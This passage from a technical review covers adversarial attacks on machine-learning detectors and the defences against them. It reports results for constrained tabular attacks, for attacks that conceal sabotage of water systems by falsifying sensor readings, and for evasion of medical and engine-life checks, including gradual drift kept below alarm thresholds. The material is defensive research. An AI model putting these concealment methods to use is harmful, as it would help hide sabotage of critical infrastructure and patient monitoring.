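Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules as a defence. They paired important features and, for each pair, added a new feature that is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. An attacker who moves one value across its average must also change the new feature, which affects the retrained model's prediction.

MOEVA's success against the neural networks fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic. The loan attack also needed about 100 generations to reach 84% success, compared with 12 before, so the rules increased the attacker's computation by more than they reduced success. Against the botnet random forest, success rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.6%.

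The fall to 0% may be due as much to the search as to the defence. An attacker who knows the formula can recalculate the new feature after every change, so the rule need not be an obstacle. Any lasting protection would have to come from the way the model uses the extra features.

Training on valid adversarial examples had a comparable effect. It reduced MOEVA's success on the neural networks to 85.2% for loans and 0.8% for botnet traffic. On the random forest for loans, retraining alone cut success from 41.5% to 3.9%, and retraining combined with the extra rules cut success to 0.8%.

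### CAPGD and CAA

MOEVA is slow, so Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) returned to gradient-based attacks in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They suspected four weaknesses in C-PGD: its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, it doesn't adjust when progress stops, it can get stuck among invalid inputs, and it always starts from the original record.

The new attack, CAPGD, starts with a large step and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps have helped or the best result has not improved. Each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. After each step, it recalculates every feature that a rule sets equal to an expression, so that the rule holds again. With the loan formula, for example, it could change the amount, rate or term and then recalculate the instalment.

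The study tested five types of neural network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the range of their accuracies under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Invalid inputs count as correctly classified.

| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| Botnet | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |

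CAPGD reduced the accuracy of one of the five loan models from 68.3% to 0.2%. A tester who had only C-PGD would have concluded that the rules protected all five.

CAPGD still failed completely on botnet traffic. The researchers therefore built a combined attack, CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. CAA was the best attack in 17 of 20 settings and reduced accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD did. Only the botnet models still had accuracy that high after CAPGD, so CAA must have reduced the accuracy of at least one of them to below 2%.

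CAPGD is about 75 times faster than MOEVA, and CAA is up to five times faster. If CAPGD succeeds on a share p of the inputs, CAA needs roughly

1/75 + (1 − p)

of the time MOEVA would take alone. By this estimate, a fivefold saving requires CAPGD to succeed on about 81% of inputs. On the botnet data, where p is 0, CAA takes slightly longer than MOEVA. The 360 rules there do raise the attacker's computing cost, because they make the fast method useless, but they don't prevent the attack.

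An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), ran C-PGD before CAPGD and MOEVA. In its example, C-PGD succeeded on 17.3% of inputs, CAPGD on another 15.1% and MOEVA on a further 65.5%. Another passage gives 43.3% for the two gradient attacks, C-PGD and CAPGD, combined. With either figure, the slow search, MOEVA, produced most of the successes.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to newer, pretrained models that classify new records using labelled examples supplied as context. It includes the unaltered data as a third "attack" to provide a baseline for measuring any loss of accuracy.

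### CaFA repeats the phishing test

In 2025, Ben-Tov and colleagues reused the phishing data and ten features from the 2021 Sheatsley study, with rules learned by the same general method. Their attack, CaFA, also repairs inputs after crafting them, but it crafts them more carefully.

CaFA scales each step to the feature's normal range, rounds whole-number features and always selects exactly one value for a category. Ordered features can move by at most a thirtieth of their range. CaFA then repeats the attack, each time freezing the feature that contributes least, to change as few features as possible. Finally, a solver corrects any values that break the rules and tries to adjust as few features as it can.

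| Attack | Valid before repair | Valid after repair | Valid and fools the model after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| PGD from 2021, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD with better settings | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |

The two attacks from 2021 both had a final success rate of 60%. PGD failed on the inputs that the solver could not repair. CSP's inputs were all valid after repair, but 40% of them no longer fooled the model.

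CaFA's 87.6% shows that an attack can survive being repaired after crafting. Repair works when the input is already valid or nearly so, and fails when the solver has to undo much of the attack. Most of the difference between the 2020 and 2021 studies therefore seems to come from their attack methods. The 2020 attack changed few features and kept them consistent, while PGD in 2021 changed many and left the solver to fix them. The comparison with CaFA is imperfect because Ben-Tov and colleagues trained their own models and grouped continuous values differently when learning the rules. Their solver could also adjust up to half of the features, compared with a fifth in 2021.

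CaFA succeeded on 77.7% of inputs even without access to the learned rules, so knowing them added only about 10 percentage points. An attacker with similar data could also learn the rules. In the 2021 study, learning them took seven seconds for the phishing data and three minutes for NSL-KDD. Grouping the continuous values before that step could take days, but a random 1% of the NSL-KDD data produced nearly the same groups.

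CaFA ran roughly as fast as ordinary PGD. Most of the extra time went to the solver, which needed less computation when the attack changed fewer features.

### Stricter rules and real websites

The phishing rules were deliberately loose. On the bank marketing data described earlier, Ben-Tov and colleagues varied how strict the rules were and measured how often CaFA produced inputs that were both valid and misclassified. It succeeded about 78% of the time under rules that caught few violations, and about 30% of the time under rules close to the best balance they found.

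This is the clearest evidence that relational rules can hinder a capable attacker, but the balanced set of 5,000 rules rejected more than one in nine genuine records. CaFA could change values by at most a thirtieth of their range, which may also have helped the defender, since an attacker allowed larger changes has more valid inputs to choose from.

An input that obeys every learned rule may still be impossible to create. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected and tried to edit each one by hand to match the altered features. They evaded the model with up to about 55% of the pages. One page needed a URL one character longer with one digit fewer, and an email function in code that never runs. The edited page looked the same to visitors and still worked.

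For these pages, using the learned rules gave no better results than changing as few features as possible. The rules included obvious ones, such as that a URL cannot contain more digits than characters, but did not cover subtler relationships between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink. Some altered records therefore satisfied every rule but described a page that nobody could build.

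## How much does it help the attacker to know what normal data look like?

An attacker who wants a false input accepted has to know or guess what the check accepts. In the phishing tests described earlier, access to the learned rules raised CaFA's success rate from 77.7% to 87.6%. Normal data can help the attacker more than that when the check is a model trained on such data.

### What each level of knowledge allows

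| The attacker knows | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|
| Published plausible ranges | whether a value would pass a fixed range check, and the nearest value that would |
| A small sample of normal data | each feature's usual level, spread and daily pattern, and the strongest links between features |
| The full training data | close copies of the limits and rules a defender would learn from it, and a substitute detector |
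| The detector and its threshold | whether a false input will raise an alarm, and by what margin |

An attacker often needs only a small sample of normal data to pass a range check. Suppose the defender sets limits at the smallest and largest values in a year of records, and the attacker has one week of those records. That week's values all lie within the limits, so any false value between the week's smallest and largest will pass. With the full year, the attacker would learn only how far outside the week's range a false value could be and still pass.

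Links between features take more data to learn. A system with 43 sensors has 903 pairs of sensors, and one with 82 has 3,321. A short recording may also miss some of the ways the system operates, such as a pump that runs only at night.

An attacker who knows the detector can check whether it would flag a false input before sending it. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to leave a margin for error, because a wrong guess may raise the alarm. Each query to the plant may also raise the alarm, so black-box methods that need hundreds of queries are poorly suited to a monitored plant.

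Plant data can also help an attacker choose what to attack. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a program that generated more than 100,000 attack patterns from the records of a working water treatment plant. Each pattern is a set of states that an attacker could disturb to push the plant into abnormal operation. The patterns are meant for testing detectors, and their number doesn't show how many would go undetected.

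### Hiding sabotage in two water systems

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) ran the main early experiment on this question, described in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker is already sabotaging a water network and wants to hide it by falsifying sensor readings so that the anomaly detector wrongly outputs "safe".

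| | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | simulated water network | physical testbed in Singapore |
| Sensor readings used | 43 | 82 |
| Time between readings | 15 minutes | 1 second |
| Normal data | 365 days | 14 days |
| Acts of sabotage | 14 | 15 |

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. Because it has seen only normal readings, it reproduces those well and abnormal ones badly. If sensor i reads xᵢ and the network outputs x̂ᵢ, the error over n sensors is

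(1/n) × the sum of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The detector raises an alarm when the recent average of this error exceeds a threshold, set at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. When the attacker concealed nothing, the detector's recall, the share of readings taken during sabotage that it flagged, was 60% in the simulated system and 68% in the testbed. Its false alarm rate was about 1% on both.

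An unconstrained attacker can read and alter every sensor, for example after breaking into the central control system. A partially constrained attacker can read every sensor but alter only some. A fully constrained attacker can read and alter only the sensors in the one substation they have taken over. A data-constrained attacker has recorded only part of the normal data.

The attackers are also either white-box or black-box with respect to the detector, but here the black-box attacker cannot query it and knows only its general type.

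### Replay, search and a second autoencoder

In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. For example, the attacker could hide 50 hours of sabotage by sending the readings from 72 hours before. The attack requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector.

The iterative attack is for white-box attackers. At each time step, it does the following:

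1. Find the sensor with the largest reconstruction error.
2. Try values from that sensor's normal range and keep the one that gives the lowest average error.
3. Repeat until the average is below the threshold or the permitted number of attempts runs out.

Suppose three sensors have reconstruction errors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an alarm sounds when the mean squared error exceeds 0.05. The mean squared error is 0.153. If the attacker replaces the first sensor's reading with a value that removes its error, the mean falls to 0.033 and the alarm stops. In practice, changing one reading also affects how the network reconstructs the others, so the attacker recomputes all the errors after each change. Every substituted value comes from the sensor's normal range, so a range check on each sensor would accept it.

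The third method needs normal data but no access to the detector. The attacker trains another autoencoder on recorded normal readings, passes the sabotaged readings through it and sends the output in their place. Like projection, this replaces an abnormal set of readings with a similar set that looks normal, though not necessarily the nearest one. The attacker then rounds on/off values to 0 or 1 and corrects obvious conflicts, such as a pump that is off but has a speed above zero.

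With every sensor under the attacker's control, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Recall, simulated system | Recall, testbed | Average computing time per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 | none |
| Iterative | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2.28 s (simulated), 0.60 s (testbed) |
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.002 s (simulated), 0.005 s (testbed) |

The replay attack did at least as well as the iterative attack on both systems, even though it uses no knowledge of the detector. A recording of normal operation already contains mutually consistent values for all the sensors, so the attacker doesn't have to compute them.

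Knowledge of the detector gave the iterative attack a clear advantage over the autoencoder on the testbed, but the attack was slow to compute. Computing false readings took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. New readings arrived every second, so some false ones would probably have been late. The autoencoder took less than ten minutes to train on a laptop and then needed only milliseconds.

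An operator can still notice the sabotage when recall is low. Fifty hours in the simulated system produce 200 sets of readings. A recall of 0.14 would mean alarms on about 28 of them, and the operator might need only one to realize that something is wrong.

The autoencoder attack also worked on detectors it was not designed for. Using the simulated data, Erba and colleagues sent the same kind of altered readings to two detectors with different network designs. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other. All these detectors learn the same normal behaviour, so an attacker who can imitate that behaviour doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

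In a live test on the testbed, the detector caught four of five acts of sabotage when the attacker didn't hide them. It caught none when the attacker used either the iterative attack or the autoencoder with control of every sensor.

### Why replaying only some sensors raises more alarms

Suppose a tank fills whenever its pump runs. The pump is running now, but at this time yesterday it was off and the tank was emptying. If an attacker replays only yesterday's tank level, the detector receives two readings that are each normal but contradict each other, because the level is falling while the pump runs.

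The table shows the detector's recall for attackers who control different numbers of sensors.

| System | Sensors controlled | Replay | Iterative | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 43 of 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated | 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Simulated | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Simulated | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Simulated | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Testbed | 82 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
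| Testbed | 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Testbed | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Testbed | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Testbed | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

In the simulated system, replaying 25 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, so the attacker would have done better to leave the readings alone. Counting the pairs of sensors that combine a recorded reading with a live one helps to explain why replaying a middling number of sensors is worst for the attacker. If the attacker replays k of n sensors, there are k(n − k) such pairs, and this number is largest when k is about half of n. That fits the simulated results well and the testbed results roughly.

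Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks that change when network data arrive, repeats the 95% figure. Erba and colleagues' detailed results are less clear-cut. Replaying 40 of the 43 simulated sensors (93%) still reduced recall to 0.26 and 0.32 on the two alternative detectors. On the testbed, replay raised recall above its original level only when the attacker controlled between 15 and 60 sensors.

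Results also depend on which sensors the attacker controls. For the table, the researchers chose the sensors that their own attacks had changed most often, the best case for the attacker. They also tested attackers who had only the sensors connected to one controller. In the simulated system, replay under this limit reduced recall to 0.36, almost as low as the 0.34 of the other two attacks. One likely reason is that these sensors measure the same part of the network, so their recordings are consistent with one another. On the testbed, replay from one controller barely helped the attacker, leaving recall at 0.64, while the iterative attack reduced it to 0.12.

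The iterative attack and the autoencoder can work with only a few sensors because they adjust the false readings to fit the live ones. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a similar finding by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on a water treatment system by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors.

Access to readings from the rest of the plant also helps the attacker. When the attacker using an autoencoder could see only the sensors on the compromised controller, the detector's recall was 0.39 in the simulated system and 0.45 on the testbed. When the attacker could read everything, recall was 0.34 and 0.36.

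### How much normal data is enough?

Erba and colleagues also trained the attacker's autoencoder on random samples of the normal data, with ten networks for each sample size. These are the results for the simulated system.

| Share of normal data | Average recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | – |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
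| 5% | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The attack worked almost as well with a quarter of the data as with all of it. With less than a quarter, it became weaker on average and much less reliable, though even 5% was enough to hide most of what the detector would otherwise have caught.

On the testbed, the attack seemed to work better with less data. The detector's recall was 0.31 when the attacker had all the data, 0.26 with half, and 0.24 with a quarter or a tenth. For 5%, or about 16 hours of data, recall is 0.24 in the paper's main text but 0.50 in its appendix. The 0.50 is probably a mistake, because 0.24 fits both the results for the other sample sizes and the appendix's own statement that the attack improved as the data shrank.

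Even so, the reversal is weak evidence that less data helps. The 0.31 has no reported standard deviation and may come from a single network, while the other figures are averages of ten, so the gap could be due to chance in training. Erba and colleagues suggest that the testbed is small and repetitive enough for 16 hours of data to cover its normal behaviour. That would explain why 16 hours are enough, but not why they would be better than 14 days.

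The same percentage also gave attackers different amounts of data. Five percent of the simulated data covers 18 days but only about 1,750 sets of readings, whereas 5% of the testbed data is about 60,000 sets. Because the researchers sampled at random from the whole recording, their samples may cover more operating conditions than an attacker would see in 16 consecutive hours.

### The same attack on images, with and without normal data

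All the attacks on the water systems used normal data, so those results don't show how much the data helped. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) comes closer to measuring this, using images.

They started from 𝒩Attack, a black-box method that generates randomly altered copies of the original image, queries the classifier with them and shifts its search towards alterations that cause misclassification. It uses the tanh formula described earlier to keep pixels between 0 and 1, and has no other information about normal images.

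AdvFlow replaces tanh with a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that turns random numbers into images and images back into numbers. After training on unaltered images, the flow produces images that resemble them. The attacker converts the original image into numbers, searches near those numbers, and converts the results back into images. A small change to the numbers alters many pixels together, often along the shapes already in the picture. Projection then keeps the result within the perturbation budget.

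The researchers tested three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the probability that a detector ranks an adversarial example as more suspicious than a harmless image, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Images | Detector | 𝒩Attack | AdvFlow, untrained | AdvFlow, trained on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
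| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |
| SVHN | LID | 57.7% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 73.2% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| SVHN | Res-Flow | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

The untrained version has the same design but random parameters, and detectors found its images slightly more easily than those of 𝒩Attack, so the trained version's improvement comes from the normal data, not the network's design. The improvement is large on CIFAR-10 and small on SVHN, where one detector did slightly better against the trained version. The detectors were also trained on examples of the attack they faced, which makes the CIFAR-10 result more impressive.

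AdvFlow, which makes its adversarial examples look like normal data, did worse than 𝒩Attack against ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 949 queries, compared with 238 for 𝒩Attack, though both succeeded on more than 99% of images. On SVHN, its success rate was also lower, at 90.3% compared with 98.8%. Against adversarially trained classifiers, AdvFlow succeeded slightly more often than 𝒩Attack and needed fewer queries.

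The attacker doesn't need the classifier's own training data. Dolatabadi and colleagues got almost the same performance when they trained the flow on separate images or on a similar dataset. Keeping the training data secret may therefore offer little protection if similar data are public.

### Attacks that need no normal data

If nothing checks whether an input looks normal, the attacker can start from an input unrelated to the classifier's task. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered images from outside the classifier's usual subject matter until the classifier gave the answer they wanted. For example, an attacker could alter a picture of a digit, keeping every pixel in range, so that a classifier trained to recognize only ten kinds of animals and vehicles labels it a cat.

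Against classifiers with defences, attacks that started from unrelated images reached the attacker's chosen answer up to four times as often as attacks that started from normal images. Adversarial training covers only small changes around the training images, and unrelated images fall outside that range. In one example, classifiers gave unrelated images an average confidence of 0.53 before they were altered and 1.00 afterward.

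Two detectors for unfamiliar inputs did not stop the attacks either. They caught close to 85% of unrelated images before the attacker altered them but missed up to 99.8% afterwards. Both detectors rely on the classifier being less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and an attacker with full access to the model can raise that confidence directly, without making the image look any more normal.

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content moderation service using only its output scores and none of its training data. This approach would fail against a check that compares the input with normal data. In the water systems, for example, a set of unrelated readings would have a large reconstruction error. A defender who adds such a check forces the attacker to learn about normal data or about the check.

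### Medical attackers who know the clinical ranges

Recent medical studies usually assume that the attacker knows the published ranges. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) studies a detector for falsified vital signs and an attacker who knows these ranges but not how the detector works. The detector's last step is a plausibility filter, which cancels an alarm if every reading is in range and none has changed too fast. For heart rate, the range is 20 to 300 beats per minute and the largest permitted change is 5 per reading.

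The filter is meant to reduce false alarms, but it also cancels correct alarms when an attacker stays within the limits. The limits are loose enough that, at 25 readings per second, a false heart rate can rise from 70 to 150 in 16 readings, or about 0.6 seconds.

Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker must know the patient's current condition to mislead doctors while staying within all the limits. But their attacker may be intercepting the unencrypted readings, which show much of that condition.

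Their experiments don't show how much this knowledge helps, because the false readings followed fixed patterns and the attacker did not try to satisfy the filter. The gentlest attack adds one standard deviation to a reading over ten steps. If the standard deviation of heart rate is 15, that is less than 2 beats per step, well within the filter's limit. The filter should cancel correct alarms about such an attack whenever the patient's other readings are also within their limits. Yet detection rose by 0.2 percentage points when the filter was on. Because the filter only cancels alarms, something else must have caused the rise, such as variation between training runs. Natural jumps in other readings may have kept the filter from cancelling many alarms.

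Plausible values can still be abnormal for a particular system. In 2026, Elnawawy and colleagues simulated an attacker who falsifies pacemaker rates in intensive care records, using values from 150 to 200 beats per minute. They considered these clinically plausible, but the highest rate in the records was 130. A range check based on the records would have rejected every false value. An attacker who had seen even a small sample of the data would have had reason to choose lower rates.

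As in the 2024 glucose attack, this attacker reads the patient's other data and chooses false values that agree with it. The study doesn't compare this with an attack that ignores the other data, so it doesn't show how much reading that data helps. Conventionally trained detectors caught 65% of the false readings from the patients who were easier to attack, averaged over several datasets, attacks and detectors. Four of the five detectors had settings that would flag about half of their own normal training data, so 65% is not much better than chance.

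Detectors that follow several features over time can be much harder to fool. In the 2025 glucose study, Elnawawy and colleagues kept the false readings within physiological limits, but MAD-GAN, a detector of this kind, still caught all of them. However, the attacker had not tried to evade MAD-GAN, and according to the 2026 study, an attacker who did might succeed more often.

A simpler detector, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, missed many more false readings for one patient than for another. The first patient's glucose was often high without any attack, so a false high reading did not stand out. An attacker who had both patients' records could have predicted which one would be easier to attack unnoticed.

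## Do limits tied to recent readings hold better than fixed ranges?

A limit tied to recent readings stops an attacker from moving a value from one end of the range to the other in a single step, which a fixed range allows. In the ConfGuard experiments on predicting how long engines will last, switching to such a limit cut the share of healthy cases that an attacker could exploit undetected from 52.9% to 4.6%. Much of that protection disappeared when the attacker moved the predictions gradually.

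### Single jumps and slow drift

Zahumenský's step limit stops an attacker from adding 15 °C to an air temperature all at once, but not from adding 3 °C a minute for five minutes, because the station compares each new reading only with the last one it accepted. To catch the slower change, a check has to track small deviations over time.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared checks with and without such a memory. In both, a model of the physical process predicts the next reading, and the check measures the gap between the prediction and the actual reading. A stateless test raises an alarm when a single gap exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test also counts earlier gaps. The one they used, called CUSUM, keeps a running total S and raises an alarm when S exceeds τ:

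new S = max(0, old S + gap − δ)

The allowance δ is a little larger than the usual gap, so ordinary noise doesn't build up.

Suppose the stateless threshold is 3 degrees, and the CUSUM test uses a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5. If each prediction starts from the last reported value, an attacker facing the stateless test can add 3 degrees every time, or 30 degrees over ten readings. Against CUSUM, the attacker can add 5.5 degrees once, which brings S to 5, and then only 0.5 per reading, for a total of 10 degrees over ten readings.

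Urbina and colleagues found a similar difference in a water treatment testbed. The inlet to a tank closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker must make the reported level fall 0.3 metres behind the real one. The stateless test prevented this only with very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented it with a threshold that produced about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

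The attacker in these tests knew the model and the threshold and always stayed just below the threshold, so the detection rate was zero by design. The researchers instead measured how far the attacker could push the process per unit of time and compared that with the average time between false alarms. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) takes the same approach, on the grounds that some attacks will escape any detector.

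A better check sometimes only delays an attack. In another part of the testbed, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage equipment. This took less than three minutes against the two simpler models of the process and more than five minutes against the best one.

### What ConfGuard checks

ConfGuard's checks act on an engine's predicted remaining life, not on its raw sensor values. Arunkumar and colleagues used NASA's simulated aircraft engine data. A neural network reads a window of the last 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts how many cycles the engine has left, capped at 125. Such networks were already known to be easy to mislead. On the same engine data, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) reports that a simple one-step attack increased the prediction error of three networks by 194% to 234%.

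The experiments still help in judging limits on readings. For the main comparison, the researchers assumed that the attacker could move a prediction by up to 65 cycles, much like falsifying a reading directly. They also tested the fixed range and the history check on the same windows, with the same target for false alarms. The main difference is that remaining life never rises, while glucose and temperature can move both ways, so limits based on their recent history would have to be looser.

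The network's predictions come with a margin of 27.89 cycles on either side. If the lower end of that range is above 60 cycles, the maintenance policy orders no action, which requires a prediction of about 88 or more. A prediction below about 53 leads to immediate maintenance, and anything in between leads to an inspection. (The formula printed in the study would require a negative prediction for immediate maintenance. The figure of 53 comes from the study's own calculation of how long a drift takes.)

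The fixed range check tests whether the lower end of the range falls too far below zero, since an engine cannot have negative life left. The history check also compares the prediction with up to 30 recent ones, in three steps:

1. Subtract from each past prediction the number of cycles since the network made it. An engine predicted to last 88 cycles three cycles ago should now have 85.
2. Take the median of the results as the expected value. The lower limit always uses this countdown. For the upper limit, predictions near the cap stay as they are, because a healthy engine can remain at 125 for a long time.
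3. Raise an alarm, which sends the window to a human planner, if the new prediction is too far below the lower limit or above the upper one.

### How far an undetected attacker can move the prediction

Let f be the prediction without an attack and A the lower limit, so that the distance between them is m = f − A. If the attacker lowers the prediction by Δ, it becomes f − Δ, which is below the limit by

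A − (f − Δ) = Δ − m.

The check raises an alarm when this amount exceeds the threshold τ. The attack therefore stays undetected only if

Δ ≤ m + τ.

The same calculation works for an attacker who raises the prediction, where m is the distance to the upper limit. In both directions, the largest undetected shift is the distance to the limit plus the alarm threshold.

As a simplified example, suppose the predictions for an engine three, two and one cycles ago were 88, 86 and 88 cycles left. Subtracting the cycles that have passed since each prediction gives 85, 84 and 87, with a median of 85. The new prediction, without an attack, is 90. The study implies a threshold of about 20 for the history check and gives 24.5 for the fixed range.

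| | Fixed range | History check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the lower limit | 62.1 | 5 |
| Alarm threshold | 24.5 | 20 |
| Largest undetected fall | 86.6 | 25 |
| Lowest prediction accepted | 3.4 | 65 |

The attacker can easily push the prediction below 53 and trigger immediate maintenance when the range is fixed. The lowest prediction accepted under the history check is 65, so the attacker can cause at most an unnecessary inspection, which the study doesn't count as a successful attack.

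The history check matters even more for a failing engine. Suppose the prediction without an attack is 24 cycles and the upper limit is 26. With the check, the attacker can raise the prediction by 2 + 20 = 22 cycles, to 46, which still leads to immediate maintenance. The fixed range puts no useful limit on the increase, so an attacker could add the full 65 cycles and bring the prediction to 89, and the policy would order no action.

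### Results on 10,196 windows

Arunkumar and colleagues applied this reasoning to every window from 100 test engines. The attacker changes one window after a history of untampered predictions and must not raise an alarm. Because the check accepts every prediction between two limits, the researchers could calculate the worst case exactly instead of searching for it with an attack program. An engine counts as healthy if it actually has more than 60 cycles left and as critical if it has fewer than 25.

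| Check | Clean windows sent to a human | Healthy windows open to needless maintenance | Critical windows the attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| Last 5 predictions | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Last 10 predictions | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Last 30 predictions | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0% |

The fixed range probably stopped none of the attacks that would cause needless maintenance, because it accepts predictions down to about 3 cycles and the attacker only has to push the prediction below 53. The 52.9% figure therefore seems to reflect the attacker's budget of 65 cycles, which is too small to bring an engine at the cap of 125 below 53.

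The history check had a higher rate of false alarms than the fixed range (2.7% compared with 0.4%), which could explain part of its advantage. But on ten other engines, where both checks sent about 4.5% of clean windows to a human, the attacker could cause needless maintenance on 62.6% of healthy windows under the fixed range and 8.2% under the history check.

A check based on past predictions can also raise several false alarms in a row. It leaves rejected predictions out of the history, so if an engine's condition really changes, the check still compares new predictions with the old ones and may keep rejecting them. When the researchers set thresholds as if each window were independent, the five-prediction check rejected 14.0% of clean windows, against a target of 5%. Setting the thresholds using whole engine histories brought all the checks below the target. This method needs records from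 at least 19 engines for a 5% target, and the target is only an average. With the 30-prediction check, one engine in ten had at least 7.6% of its clean windows rejected.

The history check worked less well on harder data. On simulated engines with six operating conditions, it cut the share of critical windows an attacker could hide from 80.8% to 9.9%. On data from a compressor on the Porto metro, it cut the share from 50.0% to 18.3%. The alarm threshold for the metro data was 2.5 days, but maintenance is due under the policy when about two days remain, so the check allowed errors larger than the margin it was meant to protect. The metro data also covered only two failures, too few to set the thresholds properly, and 7.5% of clean windows went to a human.

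### Learned defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

The researchers also compared the history check with adversarial training of the prediction network and with a Mahalanobis detector. The detector measures how far a set of sensor values is from the average of the normal data, accounting for how the sensors usually vary together.

The fixed attack adds the same pattern of changes to every window and lowers predictions by about 65 cycles on average. The adaptive attacker knows the defence and searches for a change that works against it. The table shows how often each attacker caused needless maintenance on healthy engines.

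| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack on one window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| History check, 30 predictions | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector ranked first against the fixed attack, catching every attacked window and sending only 1.9% of clean ones to a human. But the adaptive attacker evaded it on every window tried, with a median undetected shift of 54.1 cycles. Unlike the history check, which limits the prediction itself, the detector limits only how unusual the sensor values look, and a network can produce a very different prediction from values that look normal.

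The adaptive figures are not quite comparable. Those for the learned defences come from a search on 1,000 windows, which may have missed some attacks, while the history check's 4.6% is an exact worst case, so the comparison favours the learned defences. But the attacker could alter only one window, and the history check is much weaker against someone who can alter many in a row.

### The patient attacker

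In another test, the attacker altered every window from when an engine started to wear, so more and more of the history consisted of predictions the attacker had influenced.

| Attacker | Needless maintenance, fixed range | Needless maintenance, 30-prediction history |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same pattern every time | 100% | 14.2% |
| Adapts to each window but ignores the check | 100% | 13.8% |
| Adapts and stays below the alarm threshold | 100% | 63.8% |

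The history check raised an alarm before any harm on every engine that the first two attackers targeted, but on none that the third, patient attacker targeted. The patient attacker lowers each prediction as far as the check allows. ConfGuard accepts the lowered prediction and adds it to the history, which lowers the limit for later windows.

The attack has to lower the prediction for an engine at the cap by about 72 cycles, from 125 to 53. Each step can lower it by at most about 21 cycles, which is the threshold of 20 plus the one cycle of life the engine is expected to lose, so the attack needs at least four windows. It will usually need more, because the median of 30 predictions hardly moves until the attacker's values make up about half of them. That may be why shorter histories did worse, with success rates of 86.8% for five predictions and 84.8% for ten.

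The 63.8% figure is an upper bound, because the researchers assumed the attacker could hit any prediction within the range their attack could reach. Even so, it is higher than the 50.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. That detector checks each window separately, so approaching gradually doesn't help an attacker. Against a patient attacker, the history check may have no advantage over the Mahalanobis detector.

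The history check also did nothing to stop a patient attacker from hiding failing engines. The attacker succeeded on 22.1% of critical windows with any of the checks, or with none. The network limited this attack because its predictions are hard to raise. The strongest changes the researchers found raised a typical prediction by only 8.8 cycles, compared with 67.0 for lowering it.

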